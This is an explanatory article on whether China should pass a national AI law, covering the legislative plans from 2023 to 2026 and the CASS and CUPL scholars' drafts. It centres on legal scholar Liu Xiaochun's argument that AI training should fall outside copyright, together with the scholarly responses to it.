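# Liu Xiaochun on whether and how China should enact a national AI law

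## China's planned AI law and Liu Xiaochun's place in the debate

Liu Xiaochun (刘晓春) is a Chinese legal scholar who has written on copyright and generative AI. China has no single national law covering AI across sectors. Its ministries and agencies regulate AI through separate rules, though the government has mentioned AI legislation in its plans every year since 2023. Chinese scholars disagree over whether the country should pass a national law soon or continue with separate rules. Liu's position is hard to determine because no statement by Liu on the timing or form of such a law has been found. One may well exist, since Chinese newspapers often interview legal academics about AI and a passing remark is easy to miss.

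Liu's known contribution is on the narrower question of whether copyright should cover the use of works to train generative AI. Liu (2024) argued in *生成式人工智能数据训练中的"非作品性使用"及其合法性证成* that it should not. The article appeared in 法学论坛, a law journal of the Shandong Law Society. In the abstract, Liu compares solutions within copyright law and does not mention a national AI statute.

The journal lists Liu at the law school of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. It is unconfirmed whether Liu still holds that post or has a role at the university's Internet law research centre. Another Liu Xiaochun, a former bank president, comments on finance, so a remark under that name is evidence of the legal scholar's views only if the affiliation matches.

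The affiliation also reveals little about Liu's opinions. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) wrote one of the two best-known unofficial drafts of an AI law, the CASS model law, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). But Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the academy's law institute, prefers separate rules first and a unified law later. The other draft is the CUPL scholars' draft of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, written by a group that included Zhang and Yang. Liu is not among its named drafters, but that does not indicate opposition to the draft.

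### How a Chinese law is made

Only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee can pass a law in the strict sense. The full congress meets once a year. The Standing Committee, with about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes most statutes.

A bill on a subject like AI would normally begin in the executive. Each year the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a legislative work plan listing the bills it intends to send to the legislature and the regulations it plans to issue itself. A ministry or agency writes the first draft of a bill. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft, consults other departments and settles disputes between them. Once the State Council approves the draft, it submits it to the Standing Committee, which has its own annual plan that sorts bills by how close they are to being debated.

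Once a bill is on the agenda, the Standing Committee usually considers it at three sessions before voting. During this process, it publishes the text for public comment, generally for at least 30 days, and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the wording between sessions. The bill passes if more than half of all Standing Committee members vote for it, and the president then promulgates it. Inclusion in an annual plan is therefore an early step and does not set a binding date.

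A different bill, against online abuse, has made visible progress. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main Internet regulator, worked with other departments on a draft and opened it to public comment in July 2026, according to *《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (Beijing News (新京报), 2026). The regulator presented the draft as part of the legislative plans. The consultation comes before any debate in the legislature, but it gives companies, lawyers and academics an official text to argue about.

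Statutes matter because they can do things that lower-ranking Chinese legal rules cannot. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Individual ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which are binding but rank lower still. A ministry can write a departmental rule quickly and without a vote in the legislature, but the Legislation Law bars it from adding to people's duties or reducing their rights unless a statute or a State Council measure provides a basis. Departmental rules also cannot create new permit requirements and can set only limited fines. Judges hearing cases against government bodies must apply statutes, but they only "refer to" departmental rules.

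These limits affect arguments about AI. Zhi told Legal Daily (法治日报), in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, that the present systems for registering algorithms, making them transparent and assessing their safety should move from departmental rules to a higher legal rank, because they would then carry more authority and work better in practice. Copyright is another example, closer to Liu's subject. The Copyright Law is a statute, so no ministry can narrow its scope by departmental rule. Legislators could do so by amending that law or by writing an exception into a new AI law, and a court might reach a similar result by interpreting the present text. Liu's conclusion about training data thus does not depend on China passing a comprehensive AI law.

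### The rules already in force

China has had AI-specific rules since 2022. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the method "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write rules for a particular technology or use and rely on the general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as the legal foundation. Four sets of departmental rules form the core.

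- The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, let users turn off personalised recommendations and require services able to sway public opinion to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments.
- The rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for synthetic media such as deepfakes and cloned voices, took effect in January 2023 and require providers to verify users' identities and mark synthetic content.
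- The Interim Measures of 2023 govern generative AI services offered to the public, with duties on training data, content, complaints and the protection of minors.
- The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require labels that users can see on AI-generated content as well as hidden identifiers in the file's metadata.

The Interim Measures come closest to a general AI regulation, but their scope is narrow. They exclude research and development that the public cannot access, so a company may build and test a model internally without being covered. They mainly address what a public chatbot might produce. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* identifies the safety and security of information content as a particular focus, and finds a tension in the provisions between controlling risk and encouraging innovation. The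 Interim Measures also require providers to use lawful training data, but they do not settle when copying a protected work for training is lawful, which is the question Liu addressed.

The pace of new AI rules has not slowed. Legal 500 lists rules on ethics review that took effect in March 2026 and rules on AI companions that followed in July. AI companions are services that simulate a personality and sustain an emotional relationship with the user. Regulators have also consulted on rules for digital virtual humans. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national enforcement campaign against AI services that had skipped registration or labelling, or had spread false information.

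In 2025, legislators amended the existing Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. It commits the state to promoting innovation in AI and also to stronger ethical oversight, better prevention of risks and closer supervision of safety. The article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for further AI rules, which removes one reason to rush a separate law.

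One argument for a national law comes from the courts. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reported warnings from experts that the lack of a unified framework was hampering the legal system as AI disputes multiplied. The article's leading example supports this argument less than it first appears to, because the court did not need an AI statute to decide it. A financial technology company in Hangzhou had told a worker that AI could replace him, and dismissed him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled for the worker because replacing him to save money was not a "material change in objective circumstances", which existing law requires for such a dismissal. The experts' complaint is stronger where existing law is unclear or where courts in different cities rule differently.

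### The legislative plans from 2023 to 2026

The State Council first put a national AI law on its annual agenda in June 2023, when it listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The May 2024 plan repeated the entry. "Preparing to submit" is a weaker commitment than the plans' other category, bills the State Council intends to submit that year, but both plans named a specific statute.

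In March 2025 the Standing Committee told the annual session of the NPC that lawmakers would "intensify research on legislation" in emerging fields including AI, the digital economy and big data, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). This language was looser than before, since research comes well before drafting. In the same report, Ma Yide, an NPC deputy and a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, urged lawmakers to move faster, arguing that AI was changing the world fast.

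Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, was more direct about timing. Zhou told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), published on 1 April. Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties for riskier uses of AI. Forum remarks do not bind the legislature, but these deserve more weight than most commentary because Zhou's committee reviews bills before the Standing Committee votes on them.

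The State Council's plan of May 2025 was consistent with Zhou's account. It no longer listed the named draft law and instead promised to advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee kept AI legislation in its own 2025 plan, according to Legal 500, so some observers went too far in taking the change as the end of the project. The government had dropped only its commitment to a specific named bill, and the new wording could cover one statute, several, or amendments like the one to the Cybersecurity Law.

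Pressure for a law grew again over the winter. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported in December that Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, had called for progress on legislation in a Legal Daily opinion article. In January 2026 China Daily described recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan that included improving AI laws, regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms, without favouring any one of these instruments. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported that another legislative official, Wang Hongyu, had indicated a tailored approach to an AI law while keeping to earlier policy thinking.

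On 11 May 2026, the State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans for the year. Legal Daily printed the relevant passages, which differ in tone. The State Council promised to improve AI governance and to "speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). The Standing Committee referred to "legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI and other matters. It asked the responsible bodies to press on with research and drafting, and said it would arrange deliberation as circumstances allowed.

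The important addition in the State Council's 2026 plan is the word "comprehensive". The 2025 wording left unclear whether the State Council was still considering a general law, and the 2026 wording makes this much more likely. It is still less definite than the 2023 and 2024 plans, because it describes a kind of legislation without naming a bill. In the 2026 plan, the State Council also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and important uses of AI, so it evidently did not see comprehensive legislation as a replacement for narrower rules.

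The Standing Committee's wording is a better guide to timing than the State Council's, because the State Council can speed up its own drafting but the Standing Committee decides when to take up a bill. Zhi explained in the interview that the AI projects are in the preparatory category of the Standing Committee's plan, so the legislature had not set a session for a first debate. The two plans suggest serious work on a general law but give little basis for predicting when it will pass.

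China continued to make rules piecemeal after the plans came out. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reopened consultation on a full revision of the State Council's regulation on Internet information services. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* that the draft has 94 articles, including a new section on services that use AI. Under that section, providers would have to label AI-generated content and could not force people to use AI-based services. If the State Council adopts the revision, these duties will rank above departmental rules but below a statute. The draft covers only Internet information services, so it is not the comprehensive AI law.

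According to Legal 500, no official draft of the law had appeared by August 2026. Whether one appeared between September and early December is less certain. Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice was still calling for AI-related legislation to move forward in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, published on 2 November (Chen, 2026). Yang runs the ministry's bureau for public legal services and was speaking at a conference on international commercial law, so the remark is weak evidence about the state of any draft.

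## Liu's argument that copyright should not cover AI training

Copyright gives authors control over certain uses of their works, especially copying. Training a generative model requires copying on a very large scale. A developer collects texts or images, stores them as a dataset and runs them through the model, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until they reflect patterns in the data.

In the abstract of the 2024 article, Liu calls training a "non-work use" (非作品性使用) and gives three reasons for keeping it outside copyright. Training is non-specific, since developers do not direct it at any individual work. It is an intermediate use in a production process. It later strengthens generative AI, which she regards as a basic tool. She also argues from incentives, a standard justification for copyright. She says generative AI changes the structure of authors' incentives but does not weaken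 them overall, so copyright need not expand to cover training.

Liu then compares two ways of freeing training from copyright. Lawmakers could exclude training from the owner's rights altogether or treat it as fair use. She describes fair use as "in first, out later" (先进后出), because the law first brings the use within the owner's rights and then excuses it. She finds exclusion better overall. Both routes let a company train without paying, but the difference between them matters if someone sues.

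### One novel under three sets of rules

Suppose a company copies a novel and several million other texts to train a chatbot. The novelist did not agree to this and wants payment.

If copyright excludes AI training outright, a novelist gains nothing by proving that a company copied her book for training, because her rights don't cover training and the company needs no defence. Liu described the limits of this exclusion in a Workers' Daily (工人日报) interview for *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？* (时, 2026). The article identifies her as director of her university's Internet law research centre, a role that had been unconfirmed. The exclusion would cover material used only in the training process, where the developer makes no independent use of a particular work. The novelist would therefore not be paid for the training itself, and to bring a claim she would need evidence of something more, such as a chatbot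 that reproduces passages of her book.

Under fair use, once the novelist proves that she owns the copyright and that the company copied the book, the company has to show that an exception applies. This is difficult under present Chinese law, as Li An (2023) explained in *机器学习的版权规则*. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve permitted uses, none of which covers machine learning in general, and its catch-all category includes only uses provided for by a statute or administrative regulation. The company must also satisfy the "three-step test", an international standard that China added to Article 24 in 2020. The test requires that an exception be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal use of the work and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. If lawmakers created an exception and the company met its terms, the novelist would again receive nothing. If the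 defence failed, the company would need a licence or owe damages.

A statutory licence would let the company copy the novel without asking, for a fee set under the law. The company would have to pay whether or not the novelist could show that training harmed her. But somebody would have to establish that her book was in the dataset and work out her share. If a developer paid 100 million yuan, split equally among ten million texts, the payment for each would be ten yuan, which may be less than the cost of tracing its owner.

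In practice, the novelist may struggle to prove the copying. The Guangzhou Internet Court heard a case about an AI drawing service that produced close copies of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. 时 reported that the court found the output infringing but refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from the training data, because there was no direct evidence that the defendant had trained on it. To address this problem, Li An would require AI providers to record and publish information about the copyrighted works they train on. Without such a duty, a right to sue over training would help the novelist much less than it appears to, and the practical difference between fair use and Liu's exclusion would be smaller.

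### Whether training uses the works

Li An's earlier article uses the same Chinese term for non-work use as Liu's but applies it to far fewer systems. Li asks whether the system takes in and produces expression. In one face-recognition project, researchers collected about half a million news photographs and extracted 44,773 images of faces. They wanted the facial features, not the photographers' creative choices, so Li would place the project outside copyright altogether.

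Li treats chatbots differently because they learn how authors arrange words, which is part of what copyright protects. Li would apply copyright to chatbot training but excuse most of it as fair use, because a model trained on many authors mostly retains common patterns that no author owns. Under this approach, authors could opt out, and training a model to imitate one particular author would infringe unless that author agreed.

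Li's point about common patterns supports Liu's claim that training is non-specific, but using many works does not by itself put training outside copyright. Someone who pirated a million novels for sale would infringe the copyright in each, even without targeting any particular one. Liu needs her other steps to explain why training differs from such piracy.

Non-specificity is also a matter of degree. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (2025), in *從技術本位到利益平衡*, point out that a model can memorise a text that is very unusual or that appears repeatedly in its training data. They argue that in the extreme case, where the dataset is one work repeated many times, the weights would amount to a copy of that work. They expect a clear difference between training a general model and later fine-tuning it on a narrow selection. Liu's 2026 wording would probably exclude fine-tuning on a single novel. It is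 less clear whether it would exclude training on one novelist's complete works, since the developer would be targeting an author but perhaps no particular book.

Liu's claim that training is an intermediate stage has an older parallel in temporary copying. A computer makes a temporary copy of a web page to display it. When governments negotiated the WIPO Copyright Treaty in 1996, a draft article would have treated such copies as reproductions and then allowed narrow exceptions. Denmark, Sweden and Norway objected that the copies should not count as reproductions at all, and the negotiators dropped the article. Li An takes this as evidence that lawmakers can exclude a technical use from copyright without relying on fair use. But Li notes that developers usually store training copies for a long time, so the rule for temporary copies does not directly apply to them.

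The player piano is a less helpful precedent for Liu. These instruments played music from perforated paper rolls, and in 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the rolls did not infringe because people could not read them as music. Congress reversed that position the next year. Li attributes the reversal to the fact that the rolls produced music for human ears, even though machines read them. A novel in a chatbot's training data is similar, because a machine processes it but it helps the chatbot write prose for human readers.

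Zhang and Wang develop this into a broader objection. Many defences of training argue that the developer is only extracting statistical patterns, so the purpose must differ from that of the original works. Zhang and Wang reply that pattern extraction is only the immediate purpose, and that the final purpose depends on the product, such as a medical assistant or a tool for writing fiction. They would have courts decide fair use case by case, looking at the product's purpose, the developer's safeguards against infringing output, the works used and the stage of training. Under their approach, the defence weakens as the risk to the market for the original works grows.

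This is a serious problem for Liu's second step, because calling a use intermediate does not establish what the final use will be. Zhang and Wang would be more sympathetic to the company in the invented case if it were building a medical assistant than a novel-writing service. Liu's rule, as she put it in 2026, does not distinguish between the two. It does have one practical advantage, because the developer of a general model often does not know what its customers will build, and a test based on final use could leave the lawfulness of training uncertain for years after the copying.

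The argument that AI models are a basic tool gives weaker support for excluding training from copyright. *技术中立视角下人工智能模型训练的著作权合理使用* (2024) starts from a very similar premise, that AI models are an underlying technical resource with widely shared benefits, but concludes instead that training should be fair use. A tool's usefulness also does not normally entitle its maker to free materials. AI companies pay for chips and electricity, for example. Unlike those inputs, a novel can be used by many developers without being used up, but that is true of most things copyright protects.

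### Whether authors lose out

Liu's claim about incentives is the most open to factual challenge, and her abstract gives no data for it. Even if overall incentives stay as strong, some authors may lose heavily while others gain. A novelist who loses readers to machine-written fiction is not helped when AI lets a screenwriter work faster. Li An accepts that a model may replace authors as a group even if it replaces no single book, and would therefore let authors opt out.

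An American case shows how hard the harm is to prove. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, the court ruled that Meta's training was fair use. According to Zhang and Wang, the judge also raised the possibility of "market dilution", in which training damages the market for the original works, but the claimants had not produced enough evidence of it.

Chinese publishers and authors' bodies have not accepted that authors can do without payment. Twenty-two publishing and media organisations called in May 2026 for developers to get permission before using works, 时 reported. Zhang Hongbo, who runs the China Written Works Copyright Society, told 时 that commercial developers should get permission in advance and pay reasonable fees, and suggested blanket licences to make this workable. These groups have an obvious financial interest, but their objections show that some of the people whose incentives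 are at issue disagree with Liu.

*生成式人工智能训练数据利用作品的法定许可* (2025) proposes using dedicated AI legislation to create a statutory licence that would work alongside fair use. It argues that fair use alone would sacrifice authors' interests, while individual licensing is slow and expensive. A statutory licence would compensate authors and prevent a company from shutting out competitors by buying up the rights to large collections. The history of the player piano offers some support for this, since large manufacturers had signed exclusive deals with music publishers and lawmakers responded with a licence that was also open to smaller firms.

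The main objection to a statutory licence is its cost. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, reject one because it would be expensive to run, and prefer a fair-use exception. *大模型数据训练的后端补偿机制* (2026) adds that the money would often go to the wrong people, because a licence pays the owners of the works in the dataset, who may not be the authors losing income to AI. The article proposes collecting money later in the process, beginning with profit-sharing agreements between AI companies and collecting societies that would fund projects and retraining for affected creators. A special tax could follow, and eventually a levy on hardware.

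This proposal separates two claims, which Liu joins, that AI leaves overall incentives intact and that copyright in training data is a poor way to compensate authors. The second could be true even if the first is false. Her case against extending copyright is stronger if it doesn't depend on the first claim, but she would then need some other answer for authors who lose their living.

### Exclusion or fair use

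Liu does not explain in the abstract why exclusion is better than fair use. Other scholars who favour exclusion give reasons that would support her, though she may not share all of them. Li An, writing only about non-expressive systems, argues that exclusion is more predictable because developers need not satisfy the vague three-step test. Exclusion also treats developers as having done nothing wrong, whereas fair use excuses what would otherwise be infringement. Li also worries that courts will distort fair use if they keep using it to accommodate new technology.

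Yuan Shuai (2024), in *数字化背景下作品非表达性使用的著作权法应对*, also favours exclusion and drafts a clause for it. People could use published works for a specific technical goal if they were not seeking to obtain the works' content or communicate it to the public. Software would remain protected. Much would depend on the wording, because a court would have to decide whether a chatbot developer seeks to "obtain the content" of a novel. Exclusion would be more predictable than fair use only if its boundary were clearer than the three-step test.

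*人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) argues against exclusion as a rigid, all-or-nothing judgment and prefers fair use because AI has many applications and changes quickly. Fair use can also carry conditions, such as an opt-out or a duty to name sources. Lawmakers could attach similar duties to an exclusion, but they would then be regulating a use they had just declared outside the author's rights.

Chinese courts have not settled the question. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* summarises a Hangzhou case about a platform where users could upload images of a copyrighted character to train models and generate new pictures. According to 时, the court held the platform liable for failing to act against infringing models and images, but said that training could count as fair use where it did not aim to reproduce original expression or harm the normal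 use of the work. In another case, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court held that AI infringes the reproduction right only when its output reproduces the original. The Shanghai approach is closer to the outcome Liu argues for, since it gives the novelist no claim over training alone.

Neither ruling has made training legally safe for developers. Wu Handong (2024) concluded in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则* that Chinese copyright law did not yet exempt training. Practising lawyers remain cautious, and 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, warn companies that loading, analysing and storing works for training may well infringe the reproduction right.

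The CUPL scholars' draft would treat some AI training as fair use. Article 24 of Zhang and Yang's text would let a developer train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differed from the data's original purpose or function, did not affect its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The developer would also have to mark the source conspicuously.

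The company could often train on the novelist's book for free under either the draft or Liu's proposal. But under the draft, she could argue that a fiction-writing service has the same purpose as her novel or that it damages her sales. Neither argument would matter under Liu's exclusion. She could also expect the draft to make the company name her book as a source. The list of sources might be very long, since the company may train on millions of texts, but it would help her prove that the company had used her novel.

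### Liu's position in 2026

Liu does not appear to have replied directly to any of these critics. Her remarks to Workers' Daily in September 2026 come closest, and they suggest that she has become more flexible about the legal route. She recommended that the Copyright Law or its implementing regulations either define training as non-work use or list it as an exception under fair use. In 2024 she had ranked the first option above the second. She may now think that either is better than continued uncertainty, but the newspaper's summary is too brief to show whether she has given up the ranking.

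Liu said regulators should deal with infringing output first, because it is easier to see and the damage is easier to measure. This would also give the industry time to work out how to comply at the training stage. She warned that placing every compliance duty on training would make checking rights more expensive for small and medium-sized companies and weaken innovation. Liu therefore favours development over protection when a company trains a model, but wants copyright enforced when the model produces an infringing copy. That would help the novelist if the chatbot reproduced her chapters, but not if it wrote competing novels that copied none of her text.

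Her answer also does not address what should happen when the company trains on a pirated copy of the novel. 时 described the rule that developers must not use pirated material as a settled consensus. Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, considers the source of training data important in judging infringement, according to 伊 (2026), in *南京航空航天大学李宗辉：训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺*. An exclusion could cover only lawfully obtained copies, but Liu's reported wording does not mention such a condition.

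Liu would put her rule in the Copyright Law and its implementing regulations. The State Council can amend the regulations without a vote in the legislature, and this route is simplest for fair use because Article 24 expressly allows administrative regulations to add exceptions. By contrast, the CUPL scholars put their training clause in a national AI law, and the 2025 proposal for a statutory licence also relies on AI legislation. Li An would accept either the Copyright Law or an AI law for the disclosure duty. Liu's choice of where to put a copyright rule is consistent with either supporting or opposing a national AI law.

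## One national law or separate rules: the scholars' drafts and Liu's response

Liu has made no known public comment on either scholars' draft, or on whether China should pass one AI law or keep adding separate rules. Her copyright remarks are weak evidence of her views on these questions. Her 2026 warning about compliance costs for smaller companies concerned training data and doesn't imply that she opposes a strict AI law, since a person could share that worry and still want strict permits for medical AI.

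Whether Liu had any part in the CASS model law is also unconfirmed. DigiChina's translation of the first version credits a research group, and many more people worked on the second. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that they were experts from 20 universities and academies and one company, including government advisers on AI legislation.

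### Two designs for a national law

The CASS group released its first version in August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* noted that the new rules on generative AI built on existing laws and left open broader questions about AI's role in society. The CASS group tried to answer those questions with a single statute and a new regulator, the National AI Office.

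The main tool is a negative list, in which the office would name the AI products and services that need a permit. Providers of everything else would only have to file basic information and a safety self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Legal 500 describes this as licensing for high-risk AI, which is mostly right, but the office would also consider a system's importance to the economy and society. Even a reliable system might therefore need a permit because so much depends on it.

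A company would need the permit before researching, developing or offering a listed product. This is much stricter than the Interim Measures, which do not regulate private research. The applicant would have to be an organisation established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. A company working without a permit could be fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

Other parts of the draft are more lenient. Regulators would run a "sandbox", in which companies test products under supervision with reduced liability, and would publish a list of minor violations that carry no penalty.

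Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, would have extra duties whether or not their models were on the list. They would have to manage risks to national security and the public, set fair terms for companies using their models, and stop serving companies that seriously broke the law. Each developer would also have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its research. This safeguard looks weak because the developer would create its own supervisor and the article gives that body no express power to stop a project.

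The group first updated the text on 7 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 and, according to MLex, kept the combination of a negative list and filing. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes a later academic proposal that would strengthen the "safe harbour", a rule limiting AI providers' liability for infringement. It is unclear whether that proposal revises either draft.

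The CUPL scholars' draft of March 2024 has no negative list. Under Zhang and Yang's text, an AI product would need a licence only where another statute or administrative regulation required one. The draft instead places special duties on "critical AI", which covers three main groups:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks
- AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity
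- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use

The draft gives no figures for that level, so regulators would decide which foundation models count.

It also creates no single AI regulator. Each ministry would supervise AI in its own field, and a national coordination mechanism would handle strategy and shared standards. Ministries know their industries better than a new office would, but a general chatbot can give medical, financial and legal advice, so it is hard to say which ministry should be responsible for it.

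Both groups say they want safety and development together. The CUPL group gives development more space, with 18 articles on promoting AI through measures such as public computing power, tax credits and insurance, compared with eight in the equivalent chapter of the first CASS version.

### A hospital system under both drafts

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to build software that reads emergency brain scans and decides which patients a doctor sees first.

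Under the CASS model law, the company would first have to check the negative list. The draft leaves the list's contents to the National AI Office, so it is unclear whether the software would be listed, though its effect on patients makes that plausible. If it were listed, the company would have to apply for a permit before starting development. The office would have ten working days for a preliminary check, then 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. A complete application could take about ten weeks.

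At that stage there may be no working software to examine, so the office could check the company's staff, funding and safety procedures, but not whether the product misses strokes. The permit to offer the finished product would probably do more for patients. China already regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, so the company might need approval from two regulators for the same product.

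Once hospitals were using the software, the company would have to make sure people could intervene or take over at any time, and audit its compliance at least every two years. It would need to reapply for the permit if a technical improvement changed the risks. The draft doesn't specify how large a change would trigger this, so a company that retrains its model every month might not know when to reapply.

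Under the CUPL scholars' draft, the software would almost certainly be critical AI because it affects people's lives. The company would need no separate AI permit, though the medical-device rules would still apply. Before launch, the company would have to assess the risks itself or hire someone to do so. The assessment would cover bias, effects on individuals, ethics review and protective measures. The company would have seven working days to register after regulators notified it that its product was critical AI. It would also have to repeat the assessment every year, keep an emergency plan and publish the contact details of the person responsible for AI protection. Health regulators would probably supervise the company and could carry out random inspections.

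The CASS model law therefore gives the state a chance to stop a bad product before any hospital buys it. The CUPL scholars' draft relies more on the company's own assessment and on later inspections. That is cheaper and faster for the company, but a serious flaw could reach patients before an inspector finds it.

Suppose the software wrongly puts a stroke patient at the back of the queue and she suffers lasting brain damage. The CASS model law lets AI "users" demand an explanation when a system greatly affects individuals' interests. It defines users as people or organisations that use AI, which describes the hospital better than the patient. The CUPL scholars' draft gives that right to anyone whose interests the system may significantly affect. She could also reject a decision made solely by AI and ask for a new one involving a person. In an emergency, though, she is unlikely to know that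 software ranked her until it is too late.

If she sued under the CASS model law, she would not have to prove that the company was careless, which would be difficult because she cannot inspect its software. A developer or provider that breached its duties under the law and caused harm would have to pay compensation unless it could prove that it was not at fault. She would probably still need to show that the company had breached its duties and that a faster scan review would have prevented the damage.

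The CUPL group would also hold users liable in some cases. According to the introduction to Zhang and Yang's text in English, the text sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misusing AI. A hospital might therefore face a claim of its own if it used the software on children when the company had designed it only for adults.

### Whether to pass one law now

In 2024 a journal at Beihang University published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. The editors wrote that the scholars' drafts had helped make support for a national AI law the mainstream view among scholars, but that its aims, structure and rules were still in dispute. The symposium is weak evidence of a consensus, since six of its eight contributors had helped write the CUPL scholars' draft.

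In the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng argued for waiting before writing a unified law. His strongest reason is that AI's uses differ so much. Rules that make sense for a video app's recommendations are little help with brain scans, and legislators who try to cover both may end up with empty principles. He also expects court cases and local experiments to show the national legislature what works. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, found this pattern in self-driving cars and financial AI, where regulators turned local pilots into national standards.

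It is hard to know when to stop waiting. Zhi says the right time depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules and regulators work. He sets no threshold for any of these, and AI changes so quickly that legislators could always say they did not yet understand it well enough.

Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years also weaken the case for his timetable. He wants clearer rules on data ownership and on how developers, providers and users share liability. These questions arise in every industry, and ministries cannot settle them with departmental rules. Zhi might reply that the legislature could settle them by amending the Civil Code or passing several narrower statutes, but legislators would then have to keep all the changes consistent, which is much of the work of writing a unified law.

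Zhi thinks missing rules hold the industry back most in an area that includes training data. Liu's copyright proposal would supply some of those rules, but this does not show that she agrees with him about waiting.

Others share Zhi's caution for different reasons. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) argues that Chinese regulators have partly treated AI as a problem of managing online content, an approach poorly suited to a productive technology. It recommends revising and repealing rules across existing branches of law, because a one-size-fits-all statute could do damage that is hard to undo. Even if the legislature later amended the statute, companies that had closed or moved abroad might not come back. Yao Xu also prefers quick, small steps, according to Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), because the wider effects of a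 new technology may take ten years to appear.

Wang Yi (2026) argues the opposite in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. Wang argues that China's scattered rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some problems unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang favors a dedicated AI law aimed at building trust. Wang teaches at Liu's university but works at the same law institute as Zhi, so the affiliation again doesn't indicate Liu's view.

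A unified law would not automatically remove these gaps and overlaps. The Chengdu company might need two approvals under the CASS model law because the drafters added a new regulator to the existing ones. The CUPL scholars' draft would not have clearly decided the Hangzhou dismissal case that Phoebe Zhang reported. Its ban on dismissing workers solely on the basis of AI seems aimed at decisions made by software, but the Hangzhou employer wanted to replace the worker with AI.

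In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan, one of the CUPL drafters, argues for a law in the form of "general provisions" that aims to promote development and sets human-centred rules. In Chinese codes, general provisions state the principles and shared concepts that more detailed parts apply. The legislature built the Civil Code this way, passing the general provisions in 2017 and the complete code in 2020. An AI law of this kind could settle the basic framework now, before AI is fully understood, and leave regulators to refine the details.

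Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, supports something similar in the Legal Daily interview. Dai wants legislation to identify the values and interests that the whole industry must consider and establish who decides each question and by what procedure. Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui (2025) also think a unified law can cope with uncertainty. In *法律如何实现动态治理*, they criticise the European Union, the United States and Japan for using law to carry out a fixed idea of governance. They want China's law to organise continuing communication between the state, companies and others, so that governance can change as AI does.

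However, a law of general provisions might not change much in practice. The Chengdu company would still need detailed rules to know how to test its software, and the same ministries would probably write them. The CUPL scholars' draft avoids this problem only because it is less general than Zhang's article suggests. It includes registration deadlines and annual assessments for critical AI. Legislators who kept those details would risk getting them wrong, as Zhi fears.

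Even so, a short statute could create permits, duties and patients' rights that departmental rules cannot, and ministries could fill in the technical details later. This is the strongest argument for Zhang's approach, and Zhi's objection about empty principles does not fully rebut it. But the statute would have to contain those duties and rights, not just worthy aims.

Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for China to speed up work on a "Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence" at a forum on 20 September 2026, according to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). His main concern is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just produce text or images. He argued that they are straining the rules on property, transactions and liability, and that the law should cover their identity, authorisation, records and control.

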